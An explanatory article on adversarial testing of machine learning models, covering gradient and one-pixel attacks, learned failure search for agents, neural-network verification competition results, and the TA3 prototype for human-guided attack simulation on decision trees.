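# Human-guided adversarial testing of machine learning models

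## What adversarial testing is and why human guidance was proposed

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking a machine learning model to find and measure its failures. Developers do it to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks take many forms, but the textbook example is a picture of a panda altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it.

GoogLeNet is an image classifier, a program that labels a picture and gives its confidence in the label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it a photograph of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a person. They had changed the copy's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*,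 a radiology overview that reprints both images.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not pick the nudges at random. A neural network learns by reducing a cost, which is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The calculus that shows how to lower the cost by adjusting the network also shows how to raise it by adjusting the picture. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value a fixed distance ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

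η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss, and η the change the attacker adds to the picture. A computer can calculate η quickly, without trial and error.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect of this small change as the sum of many small effects. Suppose some part of the classifier computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·m·n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (the first two numbers are only for illustration), each input contributes an average of 0.00007, but the total moves by 7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its expected effect on the sum is zero, so a tester could add random noise to panda photographs for a very long time without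 the classifier labeling one a gibbon.

### The basic terms

The altered panda is an adversarial input, meaning an input that someone has made or altered so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Most of the literature calls it an "adversarial example". The definition usually includes intent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites a definition that requires an attacker to have designed the input to cause a mistake, so a blurry photograph that a classifier happens to get wrong is an ordinary error. Our definition includes forbidden outputs to cover chatbots and other generative models. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), attackers also try to get around the protections that developers build in against misuse.

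How much an attack matters depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the panda case, the attacker knows the network's internals, can change every pixel slightly, and wants a wrong label. NIST's classification also includes attackers who plant bad examples in the training data, try to slow a system down for everyone else, or try to extract private records from it.

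The "knows" part has its own vocabulary. A white-box attack or test uses access to the model's internal structure, as the gradient calculation does. A black-box one does without that access and works only from what the model returns when someone queries it. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and explains white-box analysis as a way to learn how a system holds up against the worst case. (There are "gray-box" attacks in between, for instance by someone who knows a network's design but not its parameters.)

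*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes a black-box attack that used only the probabilities a classifier assigned to each label. The attack could change just one of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, but by any amount. This threat model permits a large change in one place, whereas the panda attack makes tiny changes everywhere, so a model that withstands one of these attacks could still fail under the other.

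A tester also needs a way to tell that an output is wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle might be a table of correct salaries. Machine learning models often have no oracle, because people build them to answer questions whose answers nobody has written down. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) call this a particularly pernicious case of an old problem in software testing.

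The panda attack gets around the difficulty by assuming that the label someone gave the original photograph is still correct, because the change is too small to turn a panda into anything else. Software testers use a general version of this approach called metamorphic testing, in which they transform an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that writing such transformations by hand is laborious when the model accepts a great variety of inputs. The assumption also becomes less reliable as the changes get bigger, and at some point a person has to look at the picture and label it.

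### Testing and verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot distinguished testing from verification. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe that the system will behave properly across a range of situations, including untested ones. For example, a verifier might try to prove that an image classifier assigns the same label to every possible picture within a certain distance of a given photograph.

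If testers find 12 pictures that fool a classifier, at least 12 such pictures exist. Someone who has to vouch for the system's security wants to know an upper limit on how many exist, which testing can't establish without trying every input. Goodfellow and Papernot recall Edsger Dijkstra's old remark that software testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

Test results also depend on which inputs are used. Developers have traditionally measured accuracy on naturally occurring examples, but accuracy under attack can be very different. One simple model in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with the fast gradient sign method. Both figures are correct, but the second assumes that an attacker supplies the images.

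Another weakness of testing on attacked inputs is that a failed attack may mean either that the model is strong or that the attack was weak. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fall to slower attacks that search more carefully. The value of passing the test therefore depends on how good the search was, so it matters who or what does the searching.

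Verification would remove the ambiguity, but it has other problems. The verifiers that Goodfellow and Papernot describe prove something only about the inputs close to one particular photograph, and nobody can list all the photographs that a classifier will ever receive. The choice of how close is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep the region small so that people agree everything inside it deserves the same label, though the true region of "pictures of this panda" is surely larger and less regular. Marijan and Gotlieb also report that two prominent verification methods face NP-complete problems, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow. The difficulty increases with the number of neurons in one method and with the number of input values in the other.

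In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." Verification has advanced since then, but NIST's 2025 report still describes most defences against attacks on machine learning as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. According to the report, the widely used algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that cryptographers have for some of theirs. Such proofs are a more demanding standard than proving a property of a model for images close to one photograph, but their absence suggests why people continue to put so much effort into testing.

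### The argument for human guidance

The adversarial testing described so far is largely automatic. An algorithm generates the attacks, the model responds, and the developer reads a score. Jin and Chen (2024) argue in *TA3* that people should play a bigger part. They start by comparing machine learning with conventional software, and they say the two differ in two main ways. Developers expect a deployed model to make some mistakes, but they expect a deployed program to be free of bugs. They also expect a model's inner workings to be hard to understand, while they expect to fully understand a program written by hand.

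Both contrasts are idealised, since plenty of commercial software ships with known bugs and nobody understands all of a large operating system, but there is some truth in them. If mistakes are normal, finding one more isn't very useful, and a developer would rather know how many there are and where they cluster. If nobody can read the model's logic, nobody can find the faulty line. Jin and Chen think these differences explain why model testers have relied mainly on statistics from automated runs, while program testers have relied on human judgement. Marijan and Gotlieb describe a similar split between two research communities. Machine learning researchers mostly use "testing" to mean estimating a model's accuracy, while software engineers use it to mean a broader check of how a whole system behaves, including whether it is correct, robust and reliable.

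Jin and Chen do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. A model is a program, and the space in which its errors might lie is so large that fully automated search is mostly intractable.
2. In conventional software testing, people use their knowledge to concentrate on the parts of that space where errors are likely.
3. There is no reason why people could not do the same for machine learning models.
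4. Summary statistics leave out details, about the effect of an attack and the weak aspects of a model, that an expert who steers the attacks and looks at the results can see.

Jin and Chen conclude that testers need tools for steering attack simulation, which means running an attack algorithm against one's own model under chosen settings. A tester with such a tool would choose which inputs to attack and how, examine the results, and choose again. They built a prototype called TA3 to show that this is feasible.

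The claim that the search is intractable holds for finding every error automatically or proving that none remain, because no computer can test every possible image. It is doubtful for finding some errors, which can take very little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues computed one gradient and, without expert guidance, used it to alter an image so that the model classified it as a gibbon. The case for human guidance therefore rests on the errors that such shortcuts miss.

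Jin and Chen offer no measurements for their claim about conventional software, but it is plausible, since a programmer who has just rewritten date-handling code will naturally test leap years. Automation has also worked well in software testing. Goodfellow and Papernot single out fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs to see what breaks, as having done a lot of good in computer security. The history of software testing therefore supports using both people and large amounts of simple automation.

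The step from programs to models seems the weakest of the four, if only because it fits poorly with Jin and Chen's own comparison.

Programmers know where to look for bugs because they understand the code. If a model's workings are hard to understand, it is not obvious where a tester's hunches should come from. Jin and Chen answer that testers know other useful things, about the data, the attack algorithm and the general type of model, and learn more by watching the results of each round. They may well be right, but their prototype handles only decision trees, which sort inputs through a branching series of yes-or-no questions and which Jin and Chen describe as easy to understand. They leave neural networks to future work and expect some families of models to be challenging to visualise.

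Summary statistics can hide much of what an attack does. Suppose a classifier with two possible labels gets 80 of 100 test pictures right, and an attack spoils 20 of the correct answers and, by accident, corrects all 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 80% before and after the attack, although 40 answers changed. Jin and Chen point out that attacks sometimes correct a model's errors. They also list questions that a developer would want to ask, such as whether some types of input or some parts of the model are more vulnerable than others. A developer cannot answer either question from a single success rate.

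A computer can count the spoiled and the corrected answers separately, and Jin and Chen define new measures that do so. A computer can also break the results down by type of picture, if someone has already thought of the types. The arithmetic therefore does not show that a person has to be watching. The case for an expert is stronger where nobody has yet thought of the right breakdown, because the expert might notice a pattern in the results that suggests one.

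A more modest reason to build better steering tools is that they could save developers effort, even if experts turned out to find no more failures than an algorithm does. Developers already steer attack algorithms. Jin and Chen observe that people who test these algorithms commonly go through many rounds, picking different test data and adjusting the settings each time, and that they seldom document this work and have no purpose-built interface for it.

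### What "statistical measures" can mean

When Jin and Chen object to relying on statistical measures, they mostly mean performance statistics, such as accuracy and attack success rate. These record how often the model was right, or how often an attack worked, on the items that testers tried. Test coverage and estimated failure rates are also called statistical measures, but they measure different things. Test coverage is the share of a defined set, such as the neurons in a network, that the tests have exercised. An estimated failure rate estimates the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the photographs that users will send it.

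An attack's success rate depends on whether it is counted per image or per pair of image and target label. Su and colleagues took 1,000 images and tried to make one network assign each of them to each of nine wrong labels by changing one pixel. They succeeded with at least one wrong label for 73.8% of the images, but with only 23.46% of the image-label pairs.

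## How large the input space is and where automated search fails

Jin and Chen's first premise is that the space of possible errors is mostly too large for a fully automated search. They give no figures, but the calculation is easy for a small image.

### Counting the pictures

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that Su and colleagues attacked, has 1,024 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. The input space of a classifier for such images, the set of all inputs it can receive, therefore contains 256³⁰⁷² images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, almost all of which look like static.

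The threat model limits the attacker to part of the input space, called the attack space, whose size varies enormously. An attacker who may recolour one pixel of a given 1,024-pixel photograph can choose any of the 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million colours for each. If the attacker may recolour two pixels, there are 523,776 pairs of positions and about 281 trillion colour combinations for each pair.

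| What the attacker may change in one photograph | Number of variants | Time to try them all at 10,000 model calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, to any colour | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 20 days |
| Two pixels, to any colours | about 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 470 million years |
| Every value, by at most one level | up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ | about 10¹⁴⁵⁴ years |

One fast computer could try every one-pixel change to a photograph in under three weeks, and 20 could do it in a day. For 1,000 photographs, one computer would need about 54 years. Trying every change to two or more pixels is infeasible. Jin and Chen are therefore right about searches that check every candidate, but hardly any automated tester works that way.

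### Testing at random

The simplest alternative is to test randomly drawn inputs of the kind the model will receive in use until it fails. If the model fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that the first failure comes on test number k is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p, and the average value of k is 1/p. Finding a failure in a model that fails on 1% of inputs therefore takes 100 tests on average. This average does not depend on the size of the input space, so it is the same whether the 1% of failures lie among a thousand images or among 10⁷³⁹⁸.

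Random testing takes many tests to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to test-drive them at least that far. If each test has a small probability p of revealing a failure, a tester who runs 1/p tests still has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

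Uesato and colleagues measured the problem on two simulated agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in an environment. One drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing position, and it failed if the head dropped below a set height. The typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes and had trained for only about 300,000. Testing it on as many random episodes as it had trained on would still have left about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

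Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning where failures are likely. An agent falls often early in training, and the training records show which starting positions led to a fall. The researchers trained a second neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, their program draws a batch of random starting positions, uses the predictor to rate each one, and runs the agent only from the position rated most likely to cause a failure. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Rating a position takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode.

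This method depends on early and late versions of the agent failing in related ways. For example, the probability of failure might be the difficulty of the starting position multiplied by the agent's overall tendency to fail. An early version with 100 times the final version's tendency to fail would then supply 100 times as many failures from which to learn which positions are difficult. The predictor's estimate of the final version's tendency to fail may be wrong, but that error scales all the ratings equally, so their order doesn't change.

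The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents, with the range across the five in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying starts that caused failures in training | fell back on random testing | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Learned predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

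The humanoid search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying old failures improved the search with little computation, but it failed completely for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those particular positions and still had the general weakness.

The predictor also helped to estimate how often the agents fail. A program that favours dangerous positions finds failures more often than they would naturally occur, so Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure to correct for this. If the program picks a position ten times as often as it would occur naturally, a failure there counts as one tenth. To get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts, the humanoid tests needed 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it, and the driving tests needed 750 with it and 11,000 without it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge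 that if the predictor wrongly rates some failures as very unlikely, the program will seldom pick the positions where they occur, and the estimate will often be too low.

This result supports Jin and Chen's view only in part. Concentrating on the likely places reduced the work by a factor of thousands, as they expect guidance to do, but the guidance came from a neural network rather than a person. Uesato and colleagues remark that adversarial testing usually needs either a detailed signal to follow or an expert's knowledge of the domain, and they built the predictor to work without either. People still decided what counted as a failure and which starting positions to consider, and they thought of learning from weaker agents.

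### Why size alone does not make search hard

The main objection to the first premise is that a huge space may be easy to search if it has some structure. The clearest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose a photograph has a positive total and an attacker may move each of its 3,072 values up or down by a small amount. The attack space is then a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and the lowest total lies at one of its roughly 10⁹²⁵ corners.

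*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) shows that a program can find the right corner in 3,072 evaluations. Starting from the original photograph each time, the program raises one value to its upper limit and checks whether the total falls. If it does, the program chooses the upper limit for that value, and otherwise the lower one. After testing every value, it makes all the chosen changes together. This works because the best direction for each value does not depend on the others. The resulting image is the exact worst case in the cube, so if it keeps its label, no attack within those limits can succeed.

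Over a small enough region, many neural networks behave almost linearly. DeepSearch treats the network as linear around the photograph, moves to the corner this approximation predicts, and repeats the calculation from there. It needs only the scores the network returns.

A white-box attacker can go much faster. The calculation that gives the gradient yields the slopes for all 3,072 values at once, for roughly the price of a few ordinary evaluations. The usual attack of this kind, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

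1. Start at the photograph, or at a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that has gone beyond the permitted distance.
5. Check the label. If it is still correct, return to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from a new random point.

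The fast gradient sign method, which fooled GoogLeNet, takes a single large step. Several small steps usually work better, because a slope is accurate only near the point where the program computed it.

Such an attack visits very little of the space it searches. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 test set that the competition used again in 2026. Its designers wanted photographs that attacks could not easily turn into adversarial examples, so they ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each candidate. That is at most 100,000 steps per photograph. The attack could change each value in a photograph by at most one level, which still allowed up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images.

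A person working by hand could not compete at this. In the weighted sum that explained the panda attack, moving every input in the right direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. If all the weights have the same size, choosing the directions by tossing a coin typically shifts it by only ε·m·√n. With 3,072 values, the gradient is about 55 times as effective as the coin. Someone editing pixels has no way of telling which of the 3,072 values should go up and which down, and would probably do little better than the coin. Making up the difference would mean changing each value by 55 levels instead of one, and the result would be a visibly noisy picture. (This advantage belongs to threat models that allow tiny changes to many values. A person might do better with a sticker or an odd camera angle.)

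The VNN-COMP results support the objection. Teams enter programs that try to prove that a network has some property or to find a counterexample. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that begins with projected gradient descent. On networks that sort images with 3,072 values into 100 classes, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other entry. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks with five inputs that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, it found 38, while the best entries found 47.

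So the basic program did worse in the space with fewer dimensions, probably because the slope at one point is a poor guide to points far away. Many of the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, whereas the image properties cover only inputs close to a photograph. The image networks may also have more counterexamples than anyone found, since the best program left 40 of those 200 questions unanswered.

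The number of dimensions seems to matter more for a program without access to the gradient. Another entry, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box, spreads trial points evenly through the space and then searches around the most promising ones. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, more than SuperSimple did. On safeNLP, a set of small text classifiers with 30 inputs, it found 203 and SuperSimple found 662. The two sets had different time limits, so the comparison is rough.

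### What does defeat automated search

Gradient attacks don't work on models that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees. A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold, for instance by checking whether the red value of a certain pixel is above 120. If that value is 90, raising it to 91 has no effect, and the output doesn't show that 121 would send the picture down a different branch. The output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Attackers of such models use methods that need no gradient, such as differential evolution, which Su and colleagues used for their one-pixel attack.

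For a single tree, however, a tester who can read the model can do even better by checking its endpoints, or leaves. Each leaf has a short list of conditions that an image must meet to reach it. Suppose one leaf with a wrong label requires a red value above 120 at pixel A and a blue value of at most 40 at pixel B, and the photograph has a red value of 90 at A and a blue value of 30 at B. Only pixel A needs to change, so a one-pixel attack exists. A program can check every leaf this way in a fraction of a second, even in a tree with thousands of leaves.

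The first premise fits Jin and Chen's setting poorly, because they test decision trees and assume that the tester can see inside them. If a tree reads raw pixel values, its leaves divide all 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images into few enough groups for a computer to go through every one. The leaves don't provide the correct label for each image, but that is a test oracle problem and has little to do with search. Going through every group becomes less practical when a model combines many trees. A hundred trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to 10³⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although many of these are impossible.

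Some neural networks are flat as well. VNN-COMP includes traffic-sign classifiers whose internal signals are either +1 or −1. Only three of the 13 entries settled any of the 45 questions about them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 36 counterexamples, and no entry proved any property. Some entries may not have supported this type of network, so flatness may not explain the whole result. The humanoid tests posed a similar difficulty because each episode ended in either a fall or no fall. Uesato and colleagues ruled out standard methods for finding rare events because those methods need a score for how close each attempt came to failure.

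A model can also have a slope that the attack fails to detect, which researchers call gradient masking. An image with a single value x is enough to show it. The original image has x = 0, and the attacker can choose any x from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score s = 1 − 2x and gives the right label when s is positive, so it is wrong for every x above 0.5. The slope of s is −2 everywhere, and a gradient attack can easily increase x until the label changes.

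Now suppose that the developer multiplies the score by 1,000 before turning it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the usual S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ˢ). Every label stays the same, so the classifier is still wrong for half of the range. But at x = 0, the confidence is so close to 1 that its slope is only about 10⁻⁴³¹ in size. Standard computer arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point, and the tester records an attack success rate of 0%. Trying x = 1 would expose the failure, and so would following the slope of s instead of the slope of the confidence. The second method is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one that a tester adjusts to the particular model.

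A search can also fail when the gradients are clear but don't lead to an error. SoundnessBench, another VNN-COMP test set, contains networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden where projected gradient descent would have difficulty finding them. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN, which combines several kinds of search, found 45. Teams can tune their programs to the test sets, so this result may overstate α,β-CROWN's advantage, but it shows that one algorithm may find errors that another misses.

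Text raises a different problem because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel value can when it goes from 120 to 121. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and a program can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following the gradient usually leads to numbers that match no word. The program then has to choose a real word nearby, which may affect the model differently or ruin the sentence. SafeNLP avoids this problem by letting the attacker choose any numbers within set ranges. SuperSimple's 662 counterexamples are therefore lists of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

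The number of texts is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number grows exponentially with length, and that a black-box verifier might in the worst case have to try every text, which is infeasible even at modest lengths. Replacing one word in a 20-word sentence gives only about a million variants. A program could try them all if the model is fast, but deciding which ones still mean the same thing is harder.

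Cost is another obstacle. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and noting the effect on the score, but for a small colour image this takes 3,073 queries per step. An attack of 100 steps would need about 307,000 queries, which would cost about $307 at an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent each. Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis reduce the number of queries by changing groups of neighbouring pixels together. They also warn that random changes without careful guidance may fail even after a huge number of queries. The search is harder when a service returns only a label, because the attacker sees no effect until the label changes. When the target is a physical robot, each query may require a machine, a test site and a supervisor.

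Automated search also finds only the failures its goal defines. In the driving tests, failure meant hitting a wall, so the program would not have reported a car that avoided every wall by standing still. With images, the usual goal is to make the model give a wrong label after a very small change to the image. Uesato and colleagues note that many researchers question the practical value of this goal, but that it is difficult to replace because a person has to decide the correct label after a larger change. Limiting the search to small changes lets a program check its own results, but it also excludes failures that may matter more, such as misreading a road sign half covered in snow.

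Finally, a search may keep finding the same failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that if a tester knows the failure probability of every starting position, the quickest way to make an agent fail is to run it repeatedly from the single worst one. This is ideal for finding one failure, but it reveals almost nothing about what other kinds exist. A thousand adversarial inputs may all come from one weakness. Random restarts and varied starting points help, but a program that stops at the first success does not search for other kinds of failure.

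### What verification can prove

Unlike these searches, verification can rule out failures in some regions without trying each input. The leading programs calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, if an input lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the first neuron computes 3x − 1, the result lies between −0.4 and 0.2. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 0.2. The program carries such ranges through to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every input in the region correctly.

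The ranges are often too wide because these simple calculations ignore connections between values. For example, if x is between 0.2 and 0.4, the calculated range for x − x is −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the program splits it into cases, such as one where a neuron's result is positive and one where it is negative, and calculates narrower ranges for each. Each additional neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so splitting 30 neurons can produce about a billion cases.

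In 2018, Huang, Kroening and colleagues reported in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that verification methods either handled only small networks or gave approximate answers. The methods have improved a lot since. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN resolved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182, according to Ladner and colleagues. The table shows its results on some of the test sets.

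| Test set | Parameters in each network | Inputs that may vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

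The control-system questions cover every state within the system's limits, so the program searched the entire relevant space for these tiny networks. This contradicts the first premise, but only for models with a handful of inputs.

Verification does not stop working at any single network size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but settled only 62% of the questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, involve calculations that are harder to bound. The designers had removed the easiest questions about the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, so the success rate on ordinary photographs would be higher. Another entry, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the designers had also removed most of the photographs with known counterexamples, and they warn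 that the set may fail to expose false proofs as a result. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

Networks trained with verification in mind are easier to verify but less accurate. The easiest of six such networks to verify classified 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its full range would never produce a wrong label. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the unresolved share rose to 14.3%. Running the program on those unresolved images one after another would have taken more than 16 days.

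For language models, the proofs are much narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers a single behaviour, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts. It applies to a component the researchers built for the purpose, not to the mechanism the original model had learned, and they found a counterexample outside the declared set. This is far from a proof that a commercial chatbot will never produce a forbidden answer.

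Even a finished proof can be wrong, because verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main part of VNN-COMP, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on rounded numbers, so their results can differ when an input lies almost exactly on the border between two labels.

### The first premise, corrected

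This evidence suggests that nobody can check every input, except for small models and small attack spaces, or yet prove that a large model is free of errors. Automated search can still find failures quickly when it has a useful signal to follow, each test takes little time and computation, and a program can recognise the failure. If any of these conditions is missing, the search may miss failures, whatever the size of the space.

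Testers therefore have better reason to bring in an expert when the search lacks something the expert might supply than when the input space is merely large. The expert might supply a score to follow when small changes to the input don't change the output, a promising place to start when each query takes a lot of time or money, or a description of the failure that matters.

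## How a tester steers simulated attacks in the TA3 system

TA3 (Testing Against Adversarial Attacks) is Jin and Chen's prototype for guided testing. It tests decision trees that classify small images, and it attacks them by changing single pixels.

People who run attack algorithms are often trying to find out how good the algorithm is, and a success rate and a few striking examples are enough for that. Jin and Chen want to learn how the model behaves under attack. They pose four questions:

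1. How easily does an attack succeed when someone picks its settings at random?
2. How easily does it succeed when someone picks the target pictures at random?
3. Are some types of picture more vulnerable than others?
4. Are some parts of the model more vulnerable than others?

A program can answer the questions about random settings and random pictures without a person's help, because it only has to sample and count. It can also count the failures at each branch of a decision tree. Identifying the types of picture that cause failures is harder, because the datasets have only labels such as "cat" and "truck", while the weakness might lie in dark pictures or in animals photographed against grass.

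### The One Pixel attack

TA3 uses an open-source version of the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues. To choose the pixel and its new colour, the attack uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a list of candidate solutions and improves the list by combining its members. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

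1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. Make each candidate's change to the photograph, run the classifier, and record the probability it gives to the wrong label that the attacker wants.
3. For each candidate (the "parent"), pick three members of the list at random. Compute a "child" by taking the first of the three and adding half the difference between the second and the third.
4. Score the child in the same way. If it scores higher than its parent, put it in the parent's place, and otherwise discard it.
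5. Go back to step 3, and stop when a candidate reaches a set score or after 100 rounds.

Suppose the three members picked for one child are these:

| Candidate | Position | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 20) | 200, 40, 30 |
| Second | (18, 6) | 120, 220, 90 |
| Third | (12, 10) | 60, 180, 130 |
| Child | (13, 18) | 230, 60, 10 |

The second and third differ by 6 in horizontal position, so the child lies 3 to the right of the first, and the other four numbers are calculated the same way. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign where the standard formula has a minus sign.) Early on, the candidates are spread across the picture, so the differences are large and the children land far from their parents. Later, the survivors cluster around a few promising pixels, so the differences shrink and the search automatically becomes finer.

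Differential evolution tries only a small fraction of the possible changes. On one of the neural networks that Su and colleagues attacked, it took 16,000 trials on average, about a millionth of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a small colour photograph.

Random guessing did better than one might expect on that same network, where random pixels in random colours changed the label of 49.7% of the images, compared with 68.7% for differential evolution. On another network, VGG16, random guessing changed 15.6% of the labels and differential evolution changed 63.5%. The comparison is somewhat unclear because Su and colleagues describe the random search both as making 100 tries per image and as using the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution. Still, the results suggest that only some models have so many weak pixels that a clever search hardly matters.

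An ordinary attacker can stop at the first pixel change that fools the model, but Jin and Chen also wanted to see how a model reacts to similar attacks. They therefore adjusted the algorithm to produce many altered versions of each picture. They also wrote a version for greyscale images, in which each pixel has one value instead of three.

### From one pixel to a wrong label

The tree in TA3 takes 15 numbers per image as input, rather than the pixels themselves. Jin and Chen compute these numbers, called components, by principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the image. The analysis sets the weights so that the first component varies as much as possible across the training images, the second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. With photographs, the first component is often something like overall brightness.

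For example, the search might try the child from the table above on a picture of a frog. This changes the pixel at (13, 18) from a dark grey-blue, with values 30, 40 and 50, to 230, 60 and 10. If the third component's weights for that pixel are 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, the component rises by 4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 4.6. The other 14 components also shift a little.

The picture then goes down the tree. At the first branching point, the rule might be to go left if component 1 is below 500. The frog's component 1 is about 800 with or without the new pixel, so it goes right. Further down, the rule is to go left if component 3 is below 120. The original picture has a value of 118, so it goes left to a leaf labelled "frog". The altered picture has 122.6, so it goes right and ends at a leaf labelled "truck".

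The attack worked because the frog picture was already close to a threshold. Changing a single pixel can't move a component far. If a component weights all the pixels equally, turning one pixel from black to white moves it only 1/1,024 as far as turning the whole picture from black to white would. A picture far from every threshold on its path is safe from the attack.

This also makes the search harder than it is with most neural networks, because a tree's output doesn't change between thresholds. Every altered frog image that still reaches the "frog" leaf gets the same score, so differential evolution is little better than guessing until a candidate crosses a threshold.

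A person looking at the tree could see that the frog is only 2 short of a threshold, which the attack algorithm cannot learn from the scores. This is probably the best reason for showing testers the inside of the model. But a program could use the same information more thoroughly by checking every leaf. For a tree with 256 leaves and a picture with 1,024 pixels, it would have to solve about 262,000 small algebra problems, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes.

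### What the tester sees and controls

Jin and Chen divide the tester's work into four stages, each with its own area of the screen. In attack generation, the tester sets up the attack and produces altered pictures. In data observation, the tester looks at the original and altered pictures, which TA3 can show as an animation or in a grid. In model run and analysis, the tester feeds a chosen set of pictures to the tree and watches which branches they take. In results analysis, the tester compares the outcomes using charts and summary figures.

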